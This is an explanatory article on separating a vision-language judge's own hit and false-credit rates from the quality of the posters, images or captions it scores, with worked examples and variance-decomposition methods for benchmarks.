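# How much of a vision-language judge's score comes from the judge and how much from the item judged

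## What a vision-language judge does and what its score is meant to measure

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Benchmark builders use VLMs to score what other programs produce, such as pictures, videos, posters and captions, because human raters are slow and expensive.

*Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates programs that turn a research paper into a conference poster. A vision-language model sees an image of the poster, but not the paper, and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the paper's contents. The poster's score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

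The best program in that study scored 58.21 out of 100, averaged over six VLMs. Its posters may have left out much of what the quiz covered, or the VLMs may have failed to find or understand answers that were on the posters. We can't tell which from the score alone. When given the whole paper, the same six VLMs still averaged only 66.12 on the quiz, although Pang and colleagues had instructed the question writer to ask only what the text answers explicitly. Faulty questions and the length of a paper may explain some of the missing third, but the VLMs' own limitations probably explain some of it too.

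The *judge* is the model whose answers or ratings become the benchmark score. The *item* is the thing it judges, here one poster. The *system* is the program that made the item, and the benchmark ranks systems. A *reference item* is one that certainly contains the right content, such as the original photograph when systems redraw photographs. For the poster quiz, the paper itself can be the reference item. The authors' own poster is a weaker reference because it leaves out much of the paper. Authors' posters average 774 words, against about 12,156 in the papers, so a reader may miss a question simply because the answer is not on the poster.

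### Three scoring formats

In a quiz, a person or a language model writes questions and their expected answers from a source, which may be a paper, an original image or the prompt given to an image generator. The judge answers the questions using the item, and a program compares its answers with the expected ones. The item's score is the share of answers that match, and the system's score is the average over items. A checklist is a quiz of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains three dogs.

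A rating has no correct answer to check it against. The judge receives the item, a criterion and a description of each point on a scale, and returns a number, which depends partly on how the instructions are worded. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate posters this way from 1 to 5 on six criteria, three about looks (element quality, layout balance, engagement) and three about information (clarity, completeness, logical flow). Every set of posters, including their own, averaged below 3 on engagement, and they concluded that engagement is the main bottleneck in poster generation. But their engagement prompt also included an instruction to be "very conservative when scoring", a stronger warning than in the other five prompts, so the prompt may explain some of the low engagement scores.

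In the last format, the judge receives the request and two items from different systems, and chooses the better one or calls a tie. A system's score is the share of comparisons it wins, which ranks the systems but doesn't show whether either item was any good. Choices and ratings can disagree, even when people do the judging. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected both from human raters for images from four generators. On the prompts where raters agreed most, their ratings of individual images predicted their side-by-side choices only about 70% of the time.

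### Quizzes on posters, redrawn images and captions

The poster quiz, called PaperQuiz, covers 100 machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o3 model reads the text of each paper and writes 100 questions about it, each with four options. Fifty are about details found in a single sentence or phrase, such as a dataset or a parameter setting. The other fifty are about the general argument: the problem the paper addresses, its contribution and its conclusions. Six VLMs answer the questions. Three are open models (LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Phi-4-multimodal and Llama 4 Scout) and three are closed (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3, which also wrote the questions).

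The readers may not use outside knowledge. They must name the part of the poster that supports each answer, or write "NA" if the poster doesn't contain the answer. An "NA" scores zero, while a random guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, so a reader that writes "NA" as instructed tends to give a poster a lower score than one that guesses. Pang and colleagues meant the six readers to represent an audience ranging from casual to expert. The readers' scores differ a good deal, so the average depends on which six are used.

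PaperQuiz also adjusts the raw score for length:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + 1 / max(1, L/W))

Here L is the length of the poster's text and W is the median length for the authors' posters. A poster no longer than W has its score doubled, and one twice as long has its score multiplied by 1.5. On raw scores, the full paper comes first with 66.12, ahead of the authors' posters with 59.15. After the adjustment, the authors' posters lead with 111.78 and the paper has 71.52. The length adjustment causes this reversal, not the item's content or the judge's ability, so anyone auditing the benchmark should look at the raw scores first.

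*VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the quiz to images redrawn as code. A system receives a photograph or diagram and writes SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, positions and colours. A program renders the code as a new image, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, answers a question about the original while seeing only the redrawn version. This protocol, called CodeVQA, uses 464 image-question pairs from three existing benchmarks, which cover everyday scenes, college subjects and spatial perception. A program checks the answers to the college and spatial questions against a key. The everyday questions have free-form answers, which GPT-4 marks, so their scores depend on two judges.

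In CodeVQA, a right answer is meant to show that the drawing has kept the meaning of the original, and a wrong answer that the drawing has a gap. But wrong answers can also come from the judge, the questions or the marking. Lin and colleagues also showed GPT-4o-mini the original images, and it scored 61.7, so those other sources must account for the missing 38 points. GPT-5, the best system without extra tools, scored 46.8. Compared with a perfect 100, its drawings seem to have lost more than half of the content, but they scored only about 15 points below the originals.

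The score on the original is not a strict ceiling either, though Lin and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. On the 60 questions about depth and distance, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.3 with the originals and 66.7 with GPT-5's drawings. The difference is only two questions and may be chance, but a simplified drawing may also sometimes be easier for a weak model to read than a photograph.

All of this also applies to a judge that cannot see images. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a caption can stand in for its image. A VLM writes the caption, and a text-only language model answers questions about the image from the caption alone. Here the caption is the item, the VLM is the system, and the text-only model is the judge. The benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. Yang and colleagues state that the judge's behaviour "directly determines the benchmark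 scores" of every captioning model. They compared four candidate judges and chose Qwen2.5 72B, which answered 68.98% of a fixed pool of caption questions correctly. GPT-5 did slightly better on the same captions but was about a hundred times slower.

This test treats a missing answer differently from PaperQuiz. Except on yes-or-no questions, the reader may choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which earns 1/K + 0.05 points, where K is the number of real options. With four options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from blind guessing, so a reader that can't find the answer does slightly better by saying so. *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of test in which the reader had to guess, reports that Llama 2 7B matched the expected answer to 41.34% of questions with no caption at all. Even an uninformative caption could have earned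 that score.

The natural reference for a caption is the image, but a text-only judge cannot see it. Yang and colleagues therefore had the captioning models answer the questions directly from the images. GPT-5 got close to 98% right this way, and accuracy was about nine points lower when the questions were answered from its captions. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the captions. But Qwen2.5 72B reads the captions in their main experiments, so the drop also includes any difference between GPT-5 and Qwen as readers.

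### Earlier question-answering metrics

Scoring by questions came to images from research on text summaries. *QACE* (Lee, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) was the first to use it for captions. QACE picks out the noun phrases in a caption and generates a question for each. One model answers from the caption and another from the image, and the score is the average similarity of the two answers. Lee and colleagues had three people check 200 answers from the image-reading model, and the majority accepted 69%. Even a correct answer could lower a caption's score. In one example, the man in the picture was standing on sand, and the model answered "sand" where the caption had "beach".

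Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, turned the method round to score generated images. GPT-3 writes questions from the prompt, a second language model discards those it cannot answer consistently from the prompt, and a visual question-answering model answers the rest from the image. With N questions, the score is

faithfulness = (number of answers that match the expected ones) / N

Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the score depends on both the image and the answering model. They wrote that it reaches its maximum when the image covers the prompt accurately and the answering model performs well.

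Human answers to 1,029 of the questions on 126 images helped separate the image's errors from the answering model's. When a model's answer differed from the expected one, the human answer showed whether the image or the model was wrong. mPLUG, the most accurate of the five answering models, was at fault in fewer than 25% of these cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure leaves out cases where the model gave the expected answer even though the content was missing from the image, and so credited the image wrongly.

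*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the set of generated questions with a single question. Its metric, VQAScore, inserts the whole prompt into "Does this figure show {text}?" and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. This avoids errors in generated questions, but makes the score depend on the model's confidence as well as on what it recognises.

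The Gecko metric of the same year kept the separate questions. Wiles and colleagues checked that the questions covered the prompt, removed any that the prompt didn't support, and used the answering model's probabilities instead of marking each answer right or wrong. They noted that the performance of such metrics depends on the models that write and answer the questions, and saw the ability to replace older models with better ones as an advantage. When Google's Gemini Flash replaced the earlier PaLM-2 and PaLI models, Gecko's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of prompts and from 0.55 to 0.58 on another.

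That replacement changed the question writer as well as the answerer, so it does not show how much the answerer contributed. The TIFA experiments isolate the answerer's effect better because they kept the questions the same. As the answering model's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.5%, TIFA's correlation with human ratings rose at every step, from 0.49 to 0.60. The images were also the same, so the weaker models must have added their own errors to the scores.

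### Two senses of "a judge's score"

Ji and Adar (2025), in *QuizRank*, point out that a quiz can assess either the student or the lesson. QuizRank treats an image as the lesson and a VLM as the student, and uses the VLM's score only to measure the image. It uses the text of a Wikipedia article to write questions about what the article's subject looks like, shows the VLM one candidate image at a time, and ranks the images by how many questions each helps the VLM answer.

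The score depends on who or what answers the questions. On 120 images that showed the right subject, GPT-4o answered 66% of the questions correctly on average, while human participants given the same images and questions answered 44% correctly.

"A judge's score" can therefore mean the score a judge gives an item or the score the judge itself earns. The builder of a benchmark of items wants the judge's ability to have no influence on the result. A benchmark of judges measures that ability, by scoring each model on how well it agrees with verdicts people have already given on a fixed set of items. One dataset can serve both purposes. GenAI-Bench, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues released with VQAScore, has 1,600 prompts for testing image and video generators, and more than 15,000 human ratings of the results for testing the metrics. A high score in the second use means that the metric agrees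 well with people, and it gives no information about any generator.

Someone ranking posters, pictures or captions is using the first sense. If one judge scores every item and its mistakes fall evenly across them, its ability can reasonably be expected to cancel out. Ji and Adar expect roughly this cancellation, because a capable VLM raises the baseline for all images and so is unlikely to give any single image an advantage. But a judge that reads small print badly lowers the score of a crowded poster more than that of a sparse one, so a system that tends to draw crowded posters drops in the ranking.

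## How the judge's ability gets into the score

Suppose a judge answers a set of questions about whether an item contains particular content, and the content is present for a share q of the questions. A perfect judge would give the item a score of q. A real judge sometimes misses content that is present or gives credit for content that is absent. The *hit rate*, s, is the chance that the judge gives credit when the content is present. The *false-credit rate*, f, is the chance that it gives credit when the content is absent.

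Present content adds sq to the expected score and absent content adds f(1 − q), so

expected score = sq + f(1 − q) = f + (s − f)q

If s and f are the same for two systems, A and B, then f cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

expected gap = (s − f)(qA − qB)

This formula comes from the statistics of diagnostic tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers right or wrong. They show that an imperfect judge tends to overrate poor systems and underrate good ones. The judge's score equals the true score when q = f / (1 − s + f). For a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this happens at 0.75, so the judge overrates a system with a true score of 0.6 and underrates one with a true score of 0.9.

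Both rates are averages over questions, and s is an average over the content that a system included. A poster that keeps only the headlines is easier for the judge to read than one that also keeps the parameter settings. The same judge can therefore have a different hit rate for each system.

### What the two rates depend on

The hit rate depends first on how well the judge can make out what is in the image. Tang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientPosterGen*, rendered the same passages from papers in ten-point type at several resolutions and had two VLMs transcribe them. They measured error as the number of single-character changes needed to restore the original, divided by the length of the text. GPT-5's error was 0.3% at 144 dots per inch, 7.4% at 96 and 78% at 48. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, made slightly more errors than GPT-5 at 96 dots per inch (8.9%) but fewer at 48 (60%),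 so which model reads better depends on the resolution.

Layout matters too, because a judge has to find the right passage and read the parts in a sensible order. In *Any2Poster*, Vinaykumar, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a poster program whose last step inspects each panel and adjusts type size, spacing and figures. When they removed this step, quiz accuracy on factual details fell from 60.8% to 42.0%. The adjustments add no facts to the poster, so the loss probably came from text that the readers couldn't read or that had run off its panel.

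A judge can fail at tasks that need more than reading, such as counting objects or comparing two numbers, even when the item is perfectly legible. It can also underrate a good item. The VLM used as a quality filter for *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test built from text rendered as images, marked down some flawless renderings, and people had to check its decisions.

The false-credit rate, f, depends on guessing and prior knowledge. Guessing alone gives f = 0.25 on four-option questions and f = 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. A judge may also answer correctly from prior knowledge, favor the most plausible option, or mistake a smudge for the object in the question. An instruction to answer "NA" lowers f only for judges that follow it. A judge that answers yes to every question has s = 1 and f = 1, so it gives every system full marks.

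### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. System A's posters contain 80% of the content asked about, and system B's contain 60%. A strong judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.25, while a weak one has s = 0.70 and f = 0.30.

| Judge | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Strong judge | 0.81 | 0.67 | +0.14 |
| Weak judge | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 |
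| Weak judge that reads A's layout badly | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.08 |

A scores 19 points lower under the weak judge than under the strong one. B scores 14 points lower than A under the strong judge and 8 points lower under the weak one. Changing the judge therefore affects A's score by more than the gap between A and B under either judge, although both judges rank A first.

In the last row, A packs its posters with small type, and the weak judge's hit rate falls to 0.50 for A only. A's score drops to 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.46, and B scores higher even though it contains less. A smaller drop in A's hit rate, to 0.60, would be enough to make the two systems tie.

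The judge has three separate effects here. The first is that the weak judge scores both systems lower than the strong one does. This makes any claim about an absolute score unreliable, such as "A's posters convey 62% of the paper". It doesn't distort comparisons in which one judge scores everything, but it does distort comparisons between scores from different judges. B scores higher with the strong judge (0.67) than A does with the weak one (0.62), so a new system can outscore an old one simply because its developers used a stronger judge.

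The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14 under the strong judge and 8 under the weak one, because s − f multiplies it. The measured gap is therefore not a reliable guide to how much better one system is. The order of the systems stays the same as long as s is greater than f, but it becomes harder to detect. If answers are independent, the weak judge needs about four times as many questions as the strong one to establish A's lead with the same confidence.

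The reversal comes from *judge-system interaction*, the part of a score that arises because a particular judge favours or penalises a particular system. This can spoil the ranking itself, and more questions won't help, since they only make the wrong order look more certain. (A calculation that divides up the variance in scores will usually count narrowed gaps as interaction too, because A and B lose different amounts, so a large interaction doesn't always mean a changed order.)

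*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of interaction. It measured s − f for text judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large's s − f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that may be due to chance. Even so, the two models' true accuracy in mathematics differed by 0.3 points, while Mistral Large's raw scores differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates doesn't remove this kind of error.

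An interaction can also arise through the false-credit rate. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways to get better pictures from an image generator: training it further with rewards, or having a VLM pick the best of several pictures. People saw a gap between the two methods, but a VLM judge largely missed it because it passed many of the wrong images that the VLM picker had chosen. This would be expected if the picker and the judge miss the same errors. The picker rejects images with errors that VLMs detect, so the wrong images that remain tend to be ones the judge also passes. A judge from another model family had the same problem to a lesser degree.

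### The same posters with weaker and stronger readers

Pang and colleagues report their poster quiz results separately for the three open and the three closed models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before the length adjustment. PosterAgent is their own program, and the other posters come from GPT-4o writing a web page (4o-HTML), GPT-4o drawing a picture (4o-Image), a general-purpose agent (OWL) and a program that fills in slide templates (PPTAgent).

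| Item | Details, open readers | Details, closed readers | General argument, open readers | General argument, closed readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 51.5 | 83.0 | 48.5 | 81.6 |
| Authors' poster | 51.8 | 58.1 | 49.2 | 77.6 |
| PosterAgent-4o | 53.0 | 49.2 | 52.3 | 78.4 |
| PosterAgent-Qwen | 51.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 76.7 |
| 4o-HTML | 52.5 | 48.0 | 50.8 | 75.1 |
| OWL-4o | 47.9 | 32.0 | 49.9 | 74.4 |
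| 4o-Image | 49.0 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 70.7 |
| PPTAgent-4o | 39.6 | 12.0 | 36.2 | 37.2 |

On the general argument, the closed readers scored at least 20 points higher than the open ones on everything except PPTAgent's posters. On details, the closed readers scored higher only on the full paper and the authors' posters. They scored lower on all six sets of generated posters, including by almost 28 points on PPTAgent's.

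The false-credit rate may explain why better readers found fewer facts. PPTAgent often left placeholder text in its templates or large areas blank, so its posters contained few of the answers, and the score of an empty poster is f. The closed readers' 12% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so they must often have written "NA". The open readers got 40%, probably because they guessed instead. If so, some of the closed readers' low scores on the other generated posters also reflect "NA" answers where content was missing, rather than worse reading. Counting each reader's "NA" answers would settle this.

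The closed readers also separated the items much more. 4o-Image's posters contain a lot of garbled text, yet with the open readers they came within 3 points of the authors' posters on details. With the closed readers they were 27 points behind. There is also an interaction between reader and item. Averaged over both kinds of question, the full paper ranks fifth of the eight items with open readers, at 50.0, and first with closed readers, at 82.3. A text of more than twenty pages may have been too long for the open models. The order of the six programs hardly depends on the readers, and only OWL and 4o-Image change places.

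Pang and colleagues interpret the results differently. They write that open readers score lower across all methods, and suggest that stronger perception goes with better comprehension of posters. This fits the results on questions about the general argument, but on detail questions open readers scored higher for every generated poster. Comparing the six readers one by one, they also conclude that more capable models benefit more from a poster's layout and condensed text than from a dense paper. This is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, where closed readers outscored open ones by 32 points on the full paper, 17 on the authors' posters and 11 on PosterAgent-4o's. Part of the disagreement may arise because the open and closed groups don't exactly match weak and strong readers.

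Results split by reader are also easy to misread. Vinaykumar and colleagues compare their program with PosterAgent-4o, whose scores they list as 52.95 on details and 49.17 on the general argument. Both numbers are detail scores, the first from open readers and the second from closed ones. PosterAgent-4o averaged 65.35 on the general argument, so the new program's 84.00 puts it about 19 points ahead instead of 35, assuming the readers for both programs were equally able.

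Tang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, in which two named models read the same posters and answered the same questions. On questions about details, six sets of posters scored between 52.8 and 56.2 with GPT-4o mini, a range of 3.4 points, and between 56.6 and 76.5 with o3, the stronger model, a range of about 20. The posters that GPT-5 had written as web pages scored 20 points higher with o3 than with GPT-4o mini, while those that PosterAgent had made with GPT-5 scored only 2 points higher. The ranking also changed. One version of Tang and colleagues' proposed program came first with GPT-4o mini but fourth with o3, 13 points behind the web-page posters.

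Tang and colleagues describe the web-page posters as too wordy, with type so small that people find them hard to read. Much as in the constructed example, a dense layout holds more of the content, but a weak judge can't extract it. The small type is probably the cause, though GPT-4o mini may also have trouble finding the right sentence among so many.

### One model reading a picture and its code

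Unlike the comparisons so far, which changed the reader, *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) kept the reader the same and changed the form of the item. GPT-6-Astra redrew 200 images as SVG code before seeing the four-option question that went with each image. It then answered the questions in fresh sessions from the original image, the code, or the picture that the code produces.

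The model answered 74% of the questions correctly from the originals, 69% from the code and 65% from the rendered pictures. With the code, it missed 30 questions that it had answered correctly from the original, and correctly answered 20 that it had missed. In one case it counted three buttons on a garment in the photograph but the correct four in the code, where each button is a separate shape. In two of the seven subject areas, academic material and the digital world, it scored higher from the code than from the original.

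Chance could explain some of this. Those two areas had only 23 and 25 questions, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. A split of 30 to 20 is also not strong evidence that originals are easier than code. Zhou and colleagues warn that a changed answer doesn't prove that a visual fact is missing, because guessing and reasoning also affect the result.

The comparison between code and rendering is more informative because a computer draws the picture from the code alone, so the picture can't contain any fact about the scene that the code lacks. When the model looked at the picture instead of the code, it lost 19 correct answers and gained 11. Unless the gains are chance, they must come from the model reading the picture better than the code on those questions. Some of the losses may have a simpler cause, because SVG code can include names for groups of shapes,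 which disappear when the picture is drawn. The model had also written the code, and another model might find it much less helpful.

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark of redrawn images. If the original contains everything, then q = 1 and its score is s. No redrawing could be expected to score higher with the same s. If one does, by more than chance allows, the judge must have a higher hit rate for the redrawing than for the original. GPT-4o-mini's small advantage on VCode's depth and distance questions, if it is real, would have to come from such a difference in hit rate.

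### Is quality always relative to a reader?

The formula treats q as a fact about the item, so the content is either there or it isn't. It's unclear whether a number printed three pixels high counts as there, since one reader can recover it and another can't, and at some size nobody can. This may seem to imply that an item has quality only relative to a particular reader.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a precise form. Standard information theory measures how much an input X reveals about an answer Y to an observer of unlimited ability. They limit the observer to a set V of prediction methods, and define the usable information as

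I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer left by the best method in V without the input, and the second is the uncertainty left with the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses encryption to explain how this differs from the standard measure. An encrypted text still holds all the information in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use none of it. Decrypting the text makes the information usable again. In the standard theory, processing a picture can never add information about the scene. Processing can increase usable information, though, so code can be easier to read than a photograph without contradicting that theory.

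*Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) goes further and proposes measuring image quality by this quantity, which is how much a particular, imperfect observer can learn from the image for a given task. A benchmark builder who takes this view might object to separating the judge from the item at all, because the facts on a poster don't matter if the poster is of no use to the reader.

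The objection is right when the judge is the real audience. If a product sends image captions to one particular language model, the developers should measure what that model can get out of a caption, and a hit rate that varies between captioning systems is part of the result rather than an error. The same is true of an agent that stores pictures as code for its own later use. In these cases the score describes the system together with that reader, at that resolution and with those instructions, so developers need to measure again when the reader is updated.

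Even in this case, the raw score includes more than the item's usefulness, because it also counts f, the credit the reader would earn without the content. A reader that already knows the answer gains nothing from the poster. Usable information corrects for this by subtracting what the reader can predict without the input. In the formula, the content contributes (s − f)q to the score.

Most benchmarks of posters, pictures and videos test items made for people, and the VLM only stands in for those people. The objection fails there, because an item's usefulness to the VLM matters only as far as it predicts usefulness to people. o3 gives the web-page posters higher raw detail scores than even the posters made by the papers' authors. A developer who followed those scores would put more words on each poster in smaller type, which conference visitors would struggle to read.

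## Measuring the judge's share of the score

A builder can measure how much scores depend on the choice of judge by having several judges score the same items from several systems, repeating the scoring, and dividing the variation in the scores among its possible sources. This is easier than calculating a judge's hit rate and false-credit rate, which requires knowing what each item contains.

The design has to be *crossed*, meaning every system works from the same material and every judge scores every item. For example, five programs could each make a poster for each of the same 50 papers, and four judges could each take the same quiz on all 250 posters three times. If one judge scored only program A's posters and another scored only program B's, we couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the programs or the judges.

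Measuring a judge's consistency also requires a new response to each repeated request. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service passing requests to the judges had stored their first responses, so 99.8% of repeat calls initially returned an exact copy. Such copies make any judge look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty answers because their output limit left room for a score but not for their reasoning.

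Most research on the judge's share of the score uses judges that read only text. The exceptions in this section are two video benchmarks and one test of image ratings.

### Generalizability theory

The usual method for analysing crossed data is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963 to study how reproducible a measurement is. The researcher first names the *object of measurement*, the thing the score should describe. *Facets* are the conditions that could have been different, such as the rater or the exam question. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, the object of measurement is a person, and the facets are raters, families of tasks and individual test items.

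The analysis first estimates how much each facet contributes to the variation in scores, then predicts how reproducible the results would be with more raters or questions. The researcher also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. Judges are a random facet if they stand in for other judges the builder might have used, and a fixed facet if the conclusions are only about those particular judges, as when one of them is the product's real audience.

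For a benchmark, the object of measurement is the system, and the main facets are judges and questions. The model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + judge + question + (system × judge) + (system × question) + (judge × question) + (system × judge × question) + noise

The system term is the difference between that system's average and the overall average, and the judge and question terms work the same way. The system × judge term, or judge-system interaction, is what remains of a system's average with one judge after allowing for how good the system is and how generous the judge is in general. Noise is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same item again. With a single run, noise can't be separated from the three-way term, so Anand used three runs.

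A poster quiz needs one more facet because its questions are grouped by paper. If a program makes a bad poster for one paper, it may lose points on many of the questions about that paper. An analysis that treats the questions as independent will overstate the precision of the results.

### Variance shares in the constructed example

In the previous section's made-up example, systems A and B scored 0.81 and 0.67 with a strong judge, and 0.62 and 0.54 with a weak one. The overall average is 0.66. The strong judge's average is 0.74 and the weak judge's is 0.58, so each is 0.08 from the overall average. A's average is 0.715 and B's is 0.605, so each is 0.055 from the overall average.

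From these averages alone, A's score with the strong judge should be 0.66 + 0.08 + 0.055 = 0.795. The actual score is 0.81, and the extra 0.015 is the interaction, which has the same size in every cell of a two-by-two table. The shares in the first row below are the squares of 0.08, 0.055 and 0.015, each divided by the sum of the three squares. The second row repeats the calculation for the case where the weak judge reads A's layout badly.

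| Made-up scores | Judge | System | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge: A 0.81, B 0.67. Weak judge: A 0.62, B 0.54 | 66% | 31% | 2% |
| Strong judge: A 0.81, B 0.67. Weak judge: A 0.46, B 0.54 | 82% | 1% | 17% |

In the first case the scores depend mostly on the judge, yet both judges rank A first. The judge effect cancels when one judge scores everything, and without that effect the system accounts for 93% of the remaining variance in the first case and 7% in the second, where the judges disagree about which system is better. A builder who cares about the ranking should therefore compare the system's share with the interaction's share and worry less about the judge's share.

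The shares also depend on which systems and judges are in the table. Suppose the builder adds system C, whose posters contain only 10% of the content. With the same hit and false-credit rates as before, C scores 0.32 with the strong judge and 0.34 with the weak one. In the first case, adding C reduces the judge's share from 66% to 8% and raises the system's from 31% to 85%. The judges are no better at telling A from B than before, so including a few very weak systems can make the choice of judge seem less important than it is for comparing the others.

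The same thing happens in real data. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) splits the variance in scores that text-only judges gave in several languages. For translation, language accounted for 32.5% of the variance and the judge for 0.6%. Without the one dataset in which translation quality differed between languages, language accounted for 3.0% and the judge for 4.8%.

A share shows how large the interaction is but not where it comes from, so the individual cells are worth examining too. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) used two judges that watch video to score explanations of 1,000 clips, written by eight models and by people. One model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, averaged 8.16 out of 12 with an open judge and 0.74 with a proprietary one, and it accounted for nearly all the disagreement about the ranking. Its explanations averaged 321 words, while the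 other averages ranged from 24 to 70. The study attributes the disagreement to length, because the open judge's scores rose slightly with length and the proprietary judge's fell. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak (0.14 and −0.16), and because only one system wrote at such length, it's hard to separate the effect of length from anything else unusual about its answers.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

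Anand uses the variance model to work out how far apart two systems must be before a benchmark can tell them apart. When the same judges score both systems on the same questions, the judge, question and judge × question terms are the same for both and cancel. Only noise and the terms that involve the system remain. With Q questions, J judges and R runs, the error variance of a system's average is

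V(system × question)/Q + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × judge × question)/(Q × J) + V(noise)/(Q × J × R)

and the smallest detectable difference is

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' averages, and 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. A measured gap of this size is barely statistically significant. If the true gap is exactly this large, the benchmark will detect it only about half the time. The true gap must be about 1.4 times larger for the benchmark to detect it four times out of five.

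The system × judge term is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of questions, so more questions can't make up for a judge that has trouble with A's layout. A second judge may have different problems, so averaging the two judges' scores reduces the error. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 1.96 × √(2 × V(system × judge)). For the made-up scores, this limit is about 0.08 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. In practice, two judges would be far too few to estimate it.

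To measure these terms, Anand had nine text-only judges score 42 systems, made from 14 language models with three prompt set-ups each. Each judge rated every answer three times from 0 to 5, for a total of about 350,000 ratings. The questions came from three public benchmarks, plus a set of questions Anand chose because systems scored very differently on them. Six of the judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider.

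The table also uses a reliability coefficient, the system variance divided by the sum of the system and error variances. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common threshold. The "ceiling" is the highest value one judge could reach with unlimited questions. The last two columns give the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

| Questions from | Smallest detectable difference (one of nine judges, 30 questions, one run) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
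|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Using all 80 MT-Bench questions instead of 30 reduces the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54. Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points when converted to the same scale, and none reached 0.54.

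The results depend heavily on which judges are included. With all nine, a single judge doesn't reach 0.8 on any of the four sets of questions, but with only the six current judges, a single judge reaches it on three. Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench however many questions it scores, but the estimated ceiling is 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't settle whether it can.

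Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Anand's main results use one general rating prompt throughout. In a matched comparison of eight judges, switching to MT-Bench's own prompt, with its 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose between each system's answer and a fixed opponent's, the interaction almost disappeared and the ceiling was 0.986, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Even with the order balanced, one judge needed a gap in win rate of 19 points with 30 questions, or 10 points with 500, to tell two systems apart.

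Extra judges help only if they make different errors. In a separate panel of five open models, judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family. The same model accessed through two providers gave very similar scores, so it doesn't count as two judges.

Anand's best plan for 120 judge calls per system on MT-Bench is 30 questions, four judges and one run. Three runs are useful for first measuring the noise, but after that the calls are better used on more judges and questions. Anand also warns that error bars computed by resampling only the questions, as in many papers, leave out the disagreement between judges. In these data, those error bars were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

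These numbers can't be assumed to hold for posters or images, though the algebra still applies. VLM judges differ in how well they read small type as well as in taste, so their interaction with systems could be larger. *VideoFDB* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see and speak, has three judges score the same clips from 0 to 5. On single clips, the judges agreed least about visual grounding, which is how well speech matches what is on screen. The benchmark therefore compares assistants on their averages over 105 clips. This reduces noise but leaves any preference a judge has for a particular assistant. *VideoFDB* also averages over the three judges, which reduces the effect of such a preference.

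### What the "94%" in CyclicJudge measures

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge accounts for more than 94% of benchmark variance on MT-Bench at the default setting. The calculation excludes differences between models, so this figure is not the judge's share of those differences.

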